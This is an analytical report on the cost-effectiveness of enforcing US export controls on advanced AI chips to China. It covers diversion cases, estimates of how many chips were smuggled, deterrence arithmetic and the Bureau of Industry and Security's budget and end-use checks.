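# Cost-effectiveness of enforcement measures for semiconductor export controls

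## How chip export controls are enforced

Export controls are rules about which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales to China of advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, but smugglers have continued to supply them. The exact number smuggled is unknown, but Erich Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, cites a Chinese founder's guess of more than 100,000 units of one banned model.

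The government could respond to chip smuggling by sending out more inspectors, fining more companies, paying informants, or requiring chips to transmit their location. These measures differ widely in what they cost, who pays, and how much smuggling they would stop.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later. The rules cover advanced computing chips, the supercomputers that contain them, and the machines that make advanced chips, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The machines include the lithography tools that print circuits onto silicon.

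BIS defines a controlled chip by technical thresholds, and Nvidia, the leading designer, has repeatedly built products to fall just under them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia released the A800 and H800 for China, with a slower link between chips. BIS controlled those in October 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August. None of this was smuggling, but the legality of a shipment can depend on the chip's model number and the date.

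BIS says it is worried that China could use such chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. In *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written in 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen explains why the rules are unusually broad. They apply to the whole of China because its policy of "military-civil fusion" makes military and commercial buyers hard to tell apart. They cover chipmaking tools as well as chips to stop China from making the chips it can no longer buy. Applying the rules to the whole country helps investigators because an unlicensed H100 in China should not be there, whoever owns it.

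A licence is BIS's permission for an export that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether an exporter needs one generally depends on the item's technical classification, the country, the buyer and the use, according to Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Licence requirements also cover re-exports, so a firm in Singapore that sends a controlled server on to China needs a US licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to items that foreign factories make with certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. It reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial, but since January 2026 it has reviewed those for some earlier-generation models case by case.

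### One server, from factory to data centre

H100 servers commonly hold eight chips. One shipment that Grunewald describes works out at about $33,000 per chip, including its share of the server, so a whole server sells for roughly $270,000. The manufacturer might sell one to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller to a data centre in Malaysia.

Until 19 November 2026, a chain like this generally needed no US licence unless a Chinese-headquartered or blacklisted firm was at the end of it. A new rule has since extended licensing to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

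Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that the rules or its licence do not allow. Deliberate diversion is called smuggling, and it can happen whenever the item changes hands.

Diversion can start before the server leaves the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster's guide, straw buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. People in American warehouses then replaced the manufacturer's labels with labels for an invented brand and described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Warehouse staff or a customs officer who opened a box could have noticed the mislabeling.

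A distributor's best chance of detecting an illegal purchase is to check whether the customer's story is plausible. A November 2025 indictment alleges that the operators of Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no real role in the chip industry, ordered AI chips and wrote fake contracts for end users in Malaysia and Thailand, while receiving nearly $4 million by wire from China. A salesperson might have questioned why a company with "Realtor" in its name was buying AI chips. The bank could see that the money came from China, which the contracts didn't mention.

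The next stage is freight. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, a California firm, sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and listed forwarders as the final customers, although forwarders move goods for other people and have no use for AI servers of their own. The firm was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, and it allegedly declared them under the code for low-technology consumer goods. In this case US officials did detect a problem, because the company failed a BIS check in Singapore.

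After that point, the American seller usually can't see what happens to the server. The reseller's staff know where it went, and the local police may find out. In February 2025, for example, Singapore arrested three people it suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. At the server's final destination, technicians can see whether it is in its rack and whether the building has enough power and cooling for the servers its owner claims to run. BIS listed such a mismatch as a warning sign in its May 2025 guidance.

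These cases include only schemes that investigators caught, and much of the detail is still alleged. Smugglers who falsified their paperwork more carefully would be missing from the sample. Still, most of the people in a position to notice something worked outside BIS, as warehouse workers, sales staff, bankers and technicians.

### Who enforces what

Seven US departments have some part in the chip rules, on GAO's count. The enforcement work divides roughly as follows.

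| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| BIS licensing staff | Decide licence applications, with reviewers from the Defense, Energy and State departments |
| BIS enforcement agents | Investigate violations; they can subpoena records, run undercover operations, execute warrants and make arrests |
| Export control officers | BIS officials posted abroad who visit buyers and work with local authorities |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes criminal violations |
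| Customs officers (Homeland Security) | Verify licences and seize shipments at the point of export |
| Foreign authorities | Investigate and arrest under their own laws, and share information with US agencies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the only agency that checks end users and imposes civil fines, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. The two often work on the same case at once, with BIS seeking a fine from the company while prosecutors look for evidence of a crime. In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to cover every dual-use technology, and chips are one of hundreds.

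American agents have no general power of arrest in Singapore or Malaysia, so action against a reseller there depends on the local government. Some cooperation between governments is formal, such as the network that the United States, Japan and South Korea set up in April 2024 to share information and prevent illicit technology transfer.

### The legal tools

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to confirm that an exported item is in the right place and with the right party. According to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the officials establish whether the buyer is a genuine business, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or re-exported them. They grade the check "favourable" if they found no violation, "unfavourable" if they found a violation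 or false information, and "unverified" if they could not tell, perhaps because they could not find the company. About a quarter of checks are graded unfavourable or unverified.

In 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places, including Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. For countries outside their areas, it sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents, who complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS can send a team to a given country only once every two or three years. A check establishes where a server is only on that day, so a reseller can pass and then ship the server elsewhere a month later, long before the next team visits.

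After an unfavourable check, BIS puts the buyer on a watch list for later licence applications, and agents visit the American exporter to find out what it knew. The buyer may also be added to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that controlled items may not be sent to without a licence. A committee of several departments, chaired by BIS, decides which firms to list. It needs a reasonable belief that a firm is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, which is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

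The list's weakness is that it restricts companies by name. In November 2020 the Chinese technology company Huawei, which was already on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers. A small reseller can avoid the restrictions in a similar way by registering a new company.

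Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department may also impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page, so it sets the maximum only for transactions below about $187,000. The seller of the eight-chip server could be fined up to $540,000, and the seller of a $100 million shipment up to $200 million. BIS can also deny violators their export privileges. Criminal penalties are up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison.

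Civil and criminal penalties have different knowledge requirements. BIS can impose civil fines on a strict-liability basis, so a company that ships without a required licence is liable even if it did not know it needed one. A "knowing" violation is likely to bring a larger fine. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A criminal conviction requires wilful conduct, which roughly means that the defendant knew the act was unlawful.

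BIS has not fully used this authority. Its officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in 2024 that they had never brought a case based on the high-probability part of the definition. Grunewald adds that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence of positive knowledge.

Finally, a company can voluntarily disclose its own violations to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, which usually leads to a lower penalty. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes a chip company whose screening system missed an Entity List firm because of a data entry error. The company disclosed the shipments and cooperated, and BIS significantly reduced the fine. Self-disclosure works for honest mistakes by firms that expect to stay in business, but smugglers have little reason to report themselves.

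### Why enforcement after export is hard

While a server is still in the United States, customs can open the crate and BIS can subpoena the seller. Both become much harder once the server leaves the country. Servers are also compact for their value. At $33,000 a chip, fewer than 40 servers hold $10 million worth of chips. Because the servers pass through several owners, neither BIS nor the original exporter can reliably tell where they end up.

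Discovery can therefore come very late and from outside government. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reportedly made enough processor dies for Huawei to build more than a million of its AI chips. Millions of dies had shipped by the time TechInsights, an independent research firm, examined a Huawei chip, concluded that it appeared to come from TSMC and told the company, which then reported the matter to US authorities.

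The harder problem is legal, because strict liability tends to fall on companies that BIS cannot easily reach, and a case against a company within reach depends on proving what it knew. Suppose the Singapore reseller re-exports the eight-chip server to China without a licence. It has broken the rules, but it may be a small firm with no American presence and no means of paying a large fine. The manufacturer could pay, but its sale to the distributor was lawful unless it knew or had strong reason to suspect where the server would end up. Some controls include a knowledge condition in the licence requirement itself. For example, the November 2026 rule on data centres applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. Evidence is even harder to collect inside China, because BIS has had trouble inspecting even the buyers that it licensed.

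### The measures under comparison

The most direct remedy is to give BIS more staff, especially export control officers, to carry out more end-use checks. BIS could also require importers to hire export auditors, BIS-accredited private firms that would check that chips have not been diverted. Investigators and prosecutors could bring more cases and seek penalties closer to the maximum. Congress could create whistleblower awards, as a 2025 Senate bill proposes, that pay people a share of any penalty their information leads to. Congress could also require location verification, meaning any method of confirming where an exported chip is, including having the chip send signed replies to servers at known locations.

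## How to measure leverage per dollar

Comparing measures as different as inspectors and informants takes a common unit. A convenient one is the cost of each chip kept back, meaning each chip that smugglers would have diverted without the measure but did not divert with it:

cost per chip kept back = spending ÷ (chips at risk of diversion × fall in the diversion rate)

Suppose that smugglers divert 100,000 chips a year, and that a programme costing $10 million a year cuts this by 5%. The programme stops the diversion of 5,000 chips a year at a cost of $2,000 each. Leverage per dollar is the inverse of this cost, or one chip for every additional $2,000 spent.

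The two terms in the brackets must refer to the same set of chips. In this example, the chips at risk are the 100,000 that would otherwise be diverted, and the programme reduces that number by 5%, or 5,000 chips. An analyst could also start from all the controlled chips abroad. If there were a million of them and smugglers diverted 10% a year, the same programme would lower the rate to 9.5%, and half a percentage point of a million is again 5,000 chips. Multiplying the million by 5% would overstate the programme's effect tenfold.

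Analysts can read the spending from a budget, though they may disagree about whose spending to include. They can only estimate the number of chips at risk. The fall in the diversion rate is even harder to estimate, because smugglers hide what they do and because the rules and chip prices keep changing while a new measure takes effect. Analysts also have to subtract any smuggling that moves elsewhere. If inspections in Malaysia only push smugglers into Thailand, the programme hasn't prevented any chips from being diverted.

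### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimates of chip smuggling come from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They first guessed, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. They thought that smugglers who made a serious effort could move thousands to tens of thousands a year.

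*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist had earlier given even odds that the number would exceed 12,500.

The estimate of diverted chips multiplies a guess at the number of sellers by a guess at how many chips each one sells, and repeats this with many different values to get a range of answers. The number of sellers runs from 38 to 150, based on the roughly 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal had found advertising in China, and each is assumed to sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, give about 118,000 chips a year. The estimate also includes a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were diverting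 chips in bulk.

The weak point in the 140,000-chip estimate is the number of chips sold per seller. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected implied an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of their range, and at that rate 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips. They used a higher figure because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That is reasonable, but it means most of the estimate depends on a judgement about how common large deals are.

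*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives a more detailed estimate based on evidence from both ends of the supply chain. At the export end, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) They lowered this total for allegations that might be false or overstated, then raised it for undetected smuggling. At the Chinese end, they again multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, using updated numbers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

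Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is the March 2026 indictment of people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but they specify only $510 million of that as reaching China. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. The rest were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

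The newsletter ChinaTalk has also made an estimate, and in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* smuggled chips are one part of a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That total includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely, so Epoch AI's figure for smuggling would be closer to a quarter of it. Epoch AI set the annual estimates side by side, in numbers of chips:

| Estimate | Year | Median | 90% range |
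|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, partly because they share guesses. ChinaTalk's analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI adapted the pair's model for the Chinese part of its own.

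Trade statistics offer a separate check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $33,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 97,000 chips. Two countries' customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so this estimate is suggestive at best, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the number of sellers.

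Estimates based only on documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years, plus 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount. Still, the gap between these millions and the billions in larger estimates suggests how much those estimates depend on inference.

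The baseline, the number of chips diverted without any new measure, is very uncertain. With Epoch AI's median for 2025, the $10 million programme that cuts diversion by 5% would cost about $710 per chip it stops from being diverted. Across the 90% range, the cost runs from about $270 to $1,800. If each measure cuts diversion by some percentage, an error in the baseline changes every measure's cost per chip by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is cheaper. The error matters much more for deciding whether any of them is worth the money.

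Leverage per dollar also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025 was equal to 480,000 H100s in computing power, because smugglers had moved on to newer models. Counting chips therefore understates how much computing power a measure withholds when it stops the newest ones.

### Nvidia's denials

For much of this time, Nvidia disputed that there was any diversion to estimate. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of it (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). After the AI company Anthropic called for tougher action against smuggling, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that people could sneak "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" past customs in fake baby bumps or with live lobsters, according to Fortune. In December 2025 the company rejected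 as "far-fetched" a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips (Alleyne 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*).

The size of servers is a poor objection, since a smuggler can send a heavy server as ordinary freight under a false label. Nvidia's own inspections were also a weak safeguard. In one $120 million case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a broker helped a Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold about 2,400 chips in case Nvidia's staff came to look, and some weeks later the chips went to China. A manufacturer that inspected the site during those weeks could honestly report no evidence of diversion.

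By June 2026, the court cases had made the denials harder to sustain. In a letter to Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted Huang's statements with several federal prosecutions, including the Supermicro case (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Huang has since changed his position. On 1 December 2026 he told House members under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed "leakages" in a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China*.

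Nvidia therefore no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but the amount is still uncertain. Huang also said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not improperly diverted chips. If he is right, Epoch AI's tally of alleged smuggling falls by about two-fifths.

### When smuggling stops paying

How far a measure reduces diversion depends on how smugglers respond to risk. Let *m* be the profit on a successful shipment and ℓ the loss if the authorities catch it, both as shares of the shipment's value, and let *p* be the detection probability. The expected profit on each dollar shipped is

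(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × ℓ

which reaches zero when *p* = *m*/(*m* + ℓ). Above that point, a smuggler who cares only about average profit should stop.

Suppose the margin is 50%. If the smuggler loses the goods and pays a fine of twice their value, which is the legal maximum for a large shipment, ℓ is 3 and the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or 14%. If the smuggler loses only the goods, ℓ is 1 and the threshold rises to 33%.

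Actual resale margins vary a lot. Grunewald and Fist found a median resale price of 1.3 times the list price in known cases, which would yield a gross profit of about $900 million on 100,000 chips. Epoch AI lists one case in which 4,800 chips bought for about $180 million resold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In another case, about 2,000 chips bought for roughly $50 million resold for $103 million, a premium of 106%.

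| Margin (*m*) | Loses only the goods (ℓ = 1) | Loses the goods and pays twice their value (ℓ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (lower Epoch AI case) | 22% | 9% |
| 30% (Grunewald and Fist's median) | 23% | 9% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 33% | 14% |
| 106% (higher Epoch AI case) | 51% | 26% |

These are gross margins. Smugglers also pay for shell companies, freight and brokers, which lowers their net margins and therefore the thresholds.

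The formula assumes that the authorities seize the goods before the smuggler gets paid. They may instead discover the shipment months later, when the chips are already running in a Chinese data centre. The smuggler then keeps the profit and, prison aside, can lose only the fine. The threshold becomes the margin divided by the fine, which is 25% for a 50% margin and a fine of twice the goods' value. If the government can't collect the fine, no detection probability is high enough to make smuggling unprofitable.

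This may explain why smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, even though detection seemed high enough to deter it. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range from 10% to 80%. Under the full penalty, smuggling at a 30% margin should stop being worthwhile at a detection rate of just 9%. The 25% could be wrong, since Epoch AI took it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. But even if it is right, press coverage alone doesn't make a smuggler lose three times the value of a shipment. Deterrence depends on the chance that a smuggler is detected and then actually pays the penalty. For a reseller inside China, where selling the chips is legal, that chance may be close to zero.

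Detection probability also depends on how much someone smuggles. Suppose that *N* of the *S* controlled chips abroad are missing and that inspectors ask to see *n* chips at random. Rearranging a formula in CNAS's 2023 paper, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *N*/*S*)^*n*

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad are missing, 229 checks give BIS a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same checks would have only about a 0.2% chance of catching someone who diverted a single eight-chip server. If many smugglers diverted the 10,000 chips, the 90% is the chance that BIS finds a sign of large-scale smuggling, which is useful to know but poses little threat to any particular smuggler.

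Thresholds also make the return on enforcement spending uneven. If most smugglers would quit at a detection probability of 9%, raising it from 2% to 5% might achieve nothing, while raising it from 8% to 11% might stop much of the trade. Successful enforcement can also partly offset its own effect by making chips scarcer in China, which raises their price and smugglers' margins. Under the full penalty, a jump in the premium from 30% to 106% would raise the threshold from 9% to 26%.

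### Certainty and severity

A government can increase a smuggler's expected loss by catching more shipments or by raising the penalty. The economist Gary Becker made the classic argument for high penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If offenders care only about average returns, doubling the fine deters them about as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Raising a fine costs the government very little, whereas catching more people requires more investigators. The cheapest policy would then be to catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

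The formula for chips gives nearly the same answer. With a 50% margin, a 10% chance of detection and a loss of $3 per dollar shipped when caught, the smuggler expects to make 15 cents on each dollar shipped. Doubling the loss turns this into an expected loss of 15 cents, while doubling the detection probability turns it into an expected loss of 20 cents. Raising detection has a slightly larger effect because the smuggler also misses out on the profit from the additional shipments caught.

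Later evidence favours certainty more strongly. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of punishment. It found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences has much effect. A 2017 review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found that more police reliably reduce crime, but that the evidence for harsher sentences is weaker.

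Most of these studies are about street crime and prison, and a broker weighing a $100 million order probably calculates more carefully than a car thief. Smugglers might therefore respond to larger fines much as Becker predicted. But the maximum fine is already more than many small resellers could pay, so doubling it would change little for them, whereas they could still lose the goods if detection improved. Smugglers also appear to think the risk is low. Grunewald points out in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that some have been willing to describe their work to American news outlets.

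### Public cost and total cost

The cost figure in this measure depends on whose spending is counted. Public cost includes only what the government spends, while total cost also includes what companies and buyers spend to comply.

Counting only public costs can give quite a different answer from counting total costs. Grunewald estimates that export audits would cost importers about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, and that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme. At $300,000 per employee, the figure in CNAS's 2023 paper, BIS would spend between $1.8 million and $4.2 million. If the number of chips grew to ten million and the same BIS team could handle them, the public cost per chip monitored would fall by 90%, but the total cost per chip would fall only by about half, because importers would be paying $25 million.

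Public cost is the natural metric for an agency with a fixed budget. CNAS used a similar one in 2023, favouring enforcement measures that needed little government money and no new funding from Congress. But a measure can look cheap by this metric just because somebody else is paying. Total cost avoids this problem but is harder to estimate, because companies rarely publish what they spend on compliance.

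Fines complicate the public cost further, since they can offset government spending. Grunewald and Fist calculate that a $122 million increase in BIS's budget would pay for itself if it led to penalties on 2,100 H100s a year. At $30,000 a chip and a fine of twice the value, those penalties would total $126 million. This assumes that BIS imposes the maximum fine and collects all of it, in which case the increase would have a net public cost of minus $4 million.

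Cost per chip stops working as a ratio when a measure earns more than it spends. A measure that earns $10 million more than it spends and stops 10,000 chips has a cost of minus $1,000 per chip. Another that earns the same net amount but stops only 1,000 chips has a cost of minus $10,000 per chip. The second looks ten times better, even though it stops far fewer chips.

Net cost is also misleading because fines depend on people continuing to break the rules. A programme that deterred every smuggler would collect no fines, so it would look more expensive than one that let smuggling continue and fined some of the smugglers. Fines don't reduce the total cost either, because they only transfer money from the offender to the government. For any measure that brings in revenue, it is safer to report the spending, the expected revenue and the number of chips kept back separately.

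## Agency staff, site inspections and private auditors

The most direct way to catch more smugglers is to pay more people to look for them, but the money takes a while to have any effect. Congress has to appropriate it, BIS has to hire, train and post someone, that person has to visit the right building, and a colleague has to act on what they find. BIS has lost time or information at nearly every step, and some of these problems would be much cheaper to fix than others.

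### What Congress has paid for

BIS's budget rose from about $94 million in fiscal year 2013 to $191 million in fiscal year 2024, a 52% increase after inflation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Funded posts increased from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 added posts went to a new office that has little to do with export controls. It tries to keep foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. Enforcement gained 76 posts and licensing gained one.

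The budget stayed at $191 million in 2025, and that March the White House budget office withheld $20 million of it, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) then sought $303 million, an increase of $112 million. Grunewald and Fist used $122 million for the increase in their break-even calculation. The House Appropriations Committee included the full $303 million in its bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress eventually approved $235 million, a rise of 23%, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

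The administration asked for $450 million for 2027, including money for 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the agency, told a House committee in July that his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

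| Fiscal year | Total budget | Total posts | Enforcement budget | Enforcement posts | Posts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $94m | 403 | – | 171 | – |
| 2024 | $191m | 585 | $86m | 247 | 12 |
| 2026, requested | $303m | 830 | $192m | 473 | 30 |
| 2026, approved | $235m | – | $122m | 299 | 25 |
| 2027, requested | $450m | 1,077 | $301m | 669 | 65 |

The figure of 12 posts abroad comes from BIS's 2026 request, published in mid-2025. The last two figures in that column are Kessler's count of all enforcement officials stationed overseas, who may not all be export control officers.

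These requests imply a rough cost per additional enforcement employee. For 2026, BIS requested $106 million for 226 enforcement posts, or about $470,000 each. For 2027, it requested $179 million more for 370 posts, or about $480,000 each. Both figures are well above the $300,000 per employee that CNAS assumed in 2023, and presumably include equipment, travel and secure offices as well as pay.

BIS justified the number of agents by their workload. It said that each field agent was handling 23 cases, whereas FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar cases typically have 6 to 10, and that 193 more agents would bring BIS into the same range. About 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases in total, and dividing those among 343 agents would give them about 10 each, the top of that range. This assumes that the new agents don't open any new cases, although opening cases is presumably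 one reason to hire them. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS gives the workload as 26 cases per agent, which would leave each of the 343 agents with about 11.

GAO criticised how BIS arrives at such numbers. BIS last planned its workforce across the whole bureau in 2016, and stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after 2017. When GAO asked how BIS had chosen the number of posts to request, BIS described a staffing model but didn't supply it. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. Without one, Congress can't easily tell whether the next $470,000 would do more good spent on an agent in California, an analyst in Washington or part of an officer's post in Malaysia.

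### Whether BIS can use the money

BIS has been able to find staff when it had the money, which weakens the objection that a bigger budget wouldn't help because the agency can't hire. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of its 585 posts (9%) were vacant. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress gave BIS an extra $22 million, and it used some of this to create 57 temporary posts. Over the next two years it converted 56 of them into permanent ones. These filled existing vacancies, so they did not add 56 people to BIS's planned staffing.

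In the year after the invasion of Ukraine, end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 to 502, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The bureau may have achieved some of that increase by neglecting other countries.

Hiring 370 people in a year would be much harder. BIS added only 76 enforcement posts between 2013 and 2024, and another 52 by 2026. The 2026 request already allowed for some delay, since BIS expected 226 new posts to produce 176 full-time years of work in the first year, or just over nine months per recruit on average. If recruits had arrived at an even pace throughout the year, they would have produced only 113. The figures in Kessler's testimony are for approved posts rather than people at work, so the total of 299 may overstate BIS's actual strength.

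New recruits are also less useful at first. Some new analysts don't yet have clearance to search certain export databases, so they look for suspicious shipments in spreadsheets that experienced colleagues have prepared for them. BIS teaches much of the job informally, through on-the-job training and emails. A hiring surge would therefore take time from staff who already know how to find smugglers.

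All this is a reason to increase the budget steadily and to let BIS carry over money it can't spend right away. The 2026 request would have made $122 million of the $303 million requested available until spent. With that flexibility, slow hiring would delay the benefit without wasting most of the money.

BIS may also spend the money on something other than enforcement. From 2013 to 2024, enforcement got only 42% of the new posts. It received about $36 million of the $44 million increase for 2026, or 82%, and its share of the requested increase for 2027 is similar. But BIS also investigates imports to support tariffs, for which it wanted another $20 million in 2027, and it helped to arrange agreements on drug prices, according to the Commerce Department (2026).

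BIS's enforcement unit covers hundreds of technologies and American companies' participation in foreign boycotts. If a quarter of its additional effort went to chips, an extra $100 million would pay for $25 million of chip enforcement. Congress could raise that share by setting aside money for particular posts, such as officers in Southeast Asia, but BIS would then find it harder to respond when smugglers change routes.

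Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that the cost of new agents shouldn't matter much because they would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS says each agent has generated an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, but that period includes a $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In the last fiscal year before its 2026 request, BIS reported about $11.5 million in civil and criminal fines, or roughly $77,000 per agent. Agents may well pay for themselves over a decade, but fines are too irregular to rely on in an annual budget.

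Spending almost all of the new money on enforcement can also leave companies with less help in interpreting the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Distributors and banks are often better placed than BIS to notice a suspicious order. With less help, they may spend more on compliance and still miss more smuggling.

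### Officers abroad

Posting someone overseas costs more than employing them at home. For 2026, BIS budgeted about $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, which would have covered 30 export control officers. That is about $650,000 per officer if the money covered nothing else.

BIS completed just over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. If its 12 officers abroad had done all of them, each would have done about 120, at a cost of about $5,400 per check. Visiting Sentinel teams did some of the checks, so the officers averaged fewer than 120 each. But officers also have other duties, such as working with local governments, so only part of their salaries should count toward the cost of checks.

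An estimate based on the Sentinel teams is much lower. Two agents at $470,000 a year each cost about $18,000 a week, or $600 to $720 per check when they complete 25 to 30 in a week. This leaves out flights and the preparation in Washington. The true cost of an additional check is probably between the two estimates, in the low thousands of dollars.

Where BIS posts its officers may matter more than how much each one costs. According to Grunewald, a single officer has been responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that many known smuggling routes pass through. A second officer there would cost perhaps $650,000 a year and could double the number of checks. An officer in Ottawa or Helsinki would cost about the same but would see far fewer diverted AI chips.

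### What happens to an end-use check

In 2023, BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks across all the goods it controls, up 46% from 1,033 in 2013. Enforcement posts grew by 44% between 2013 and 2024, so the number of checks per post stayed about the same.

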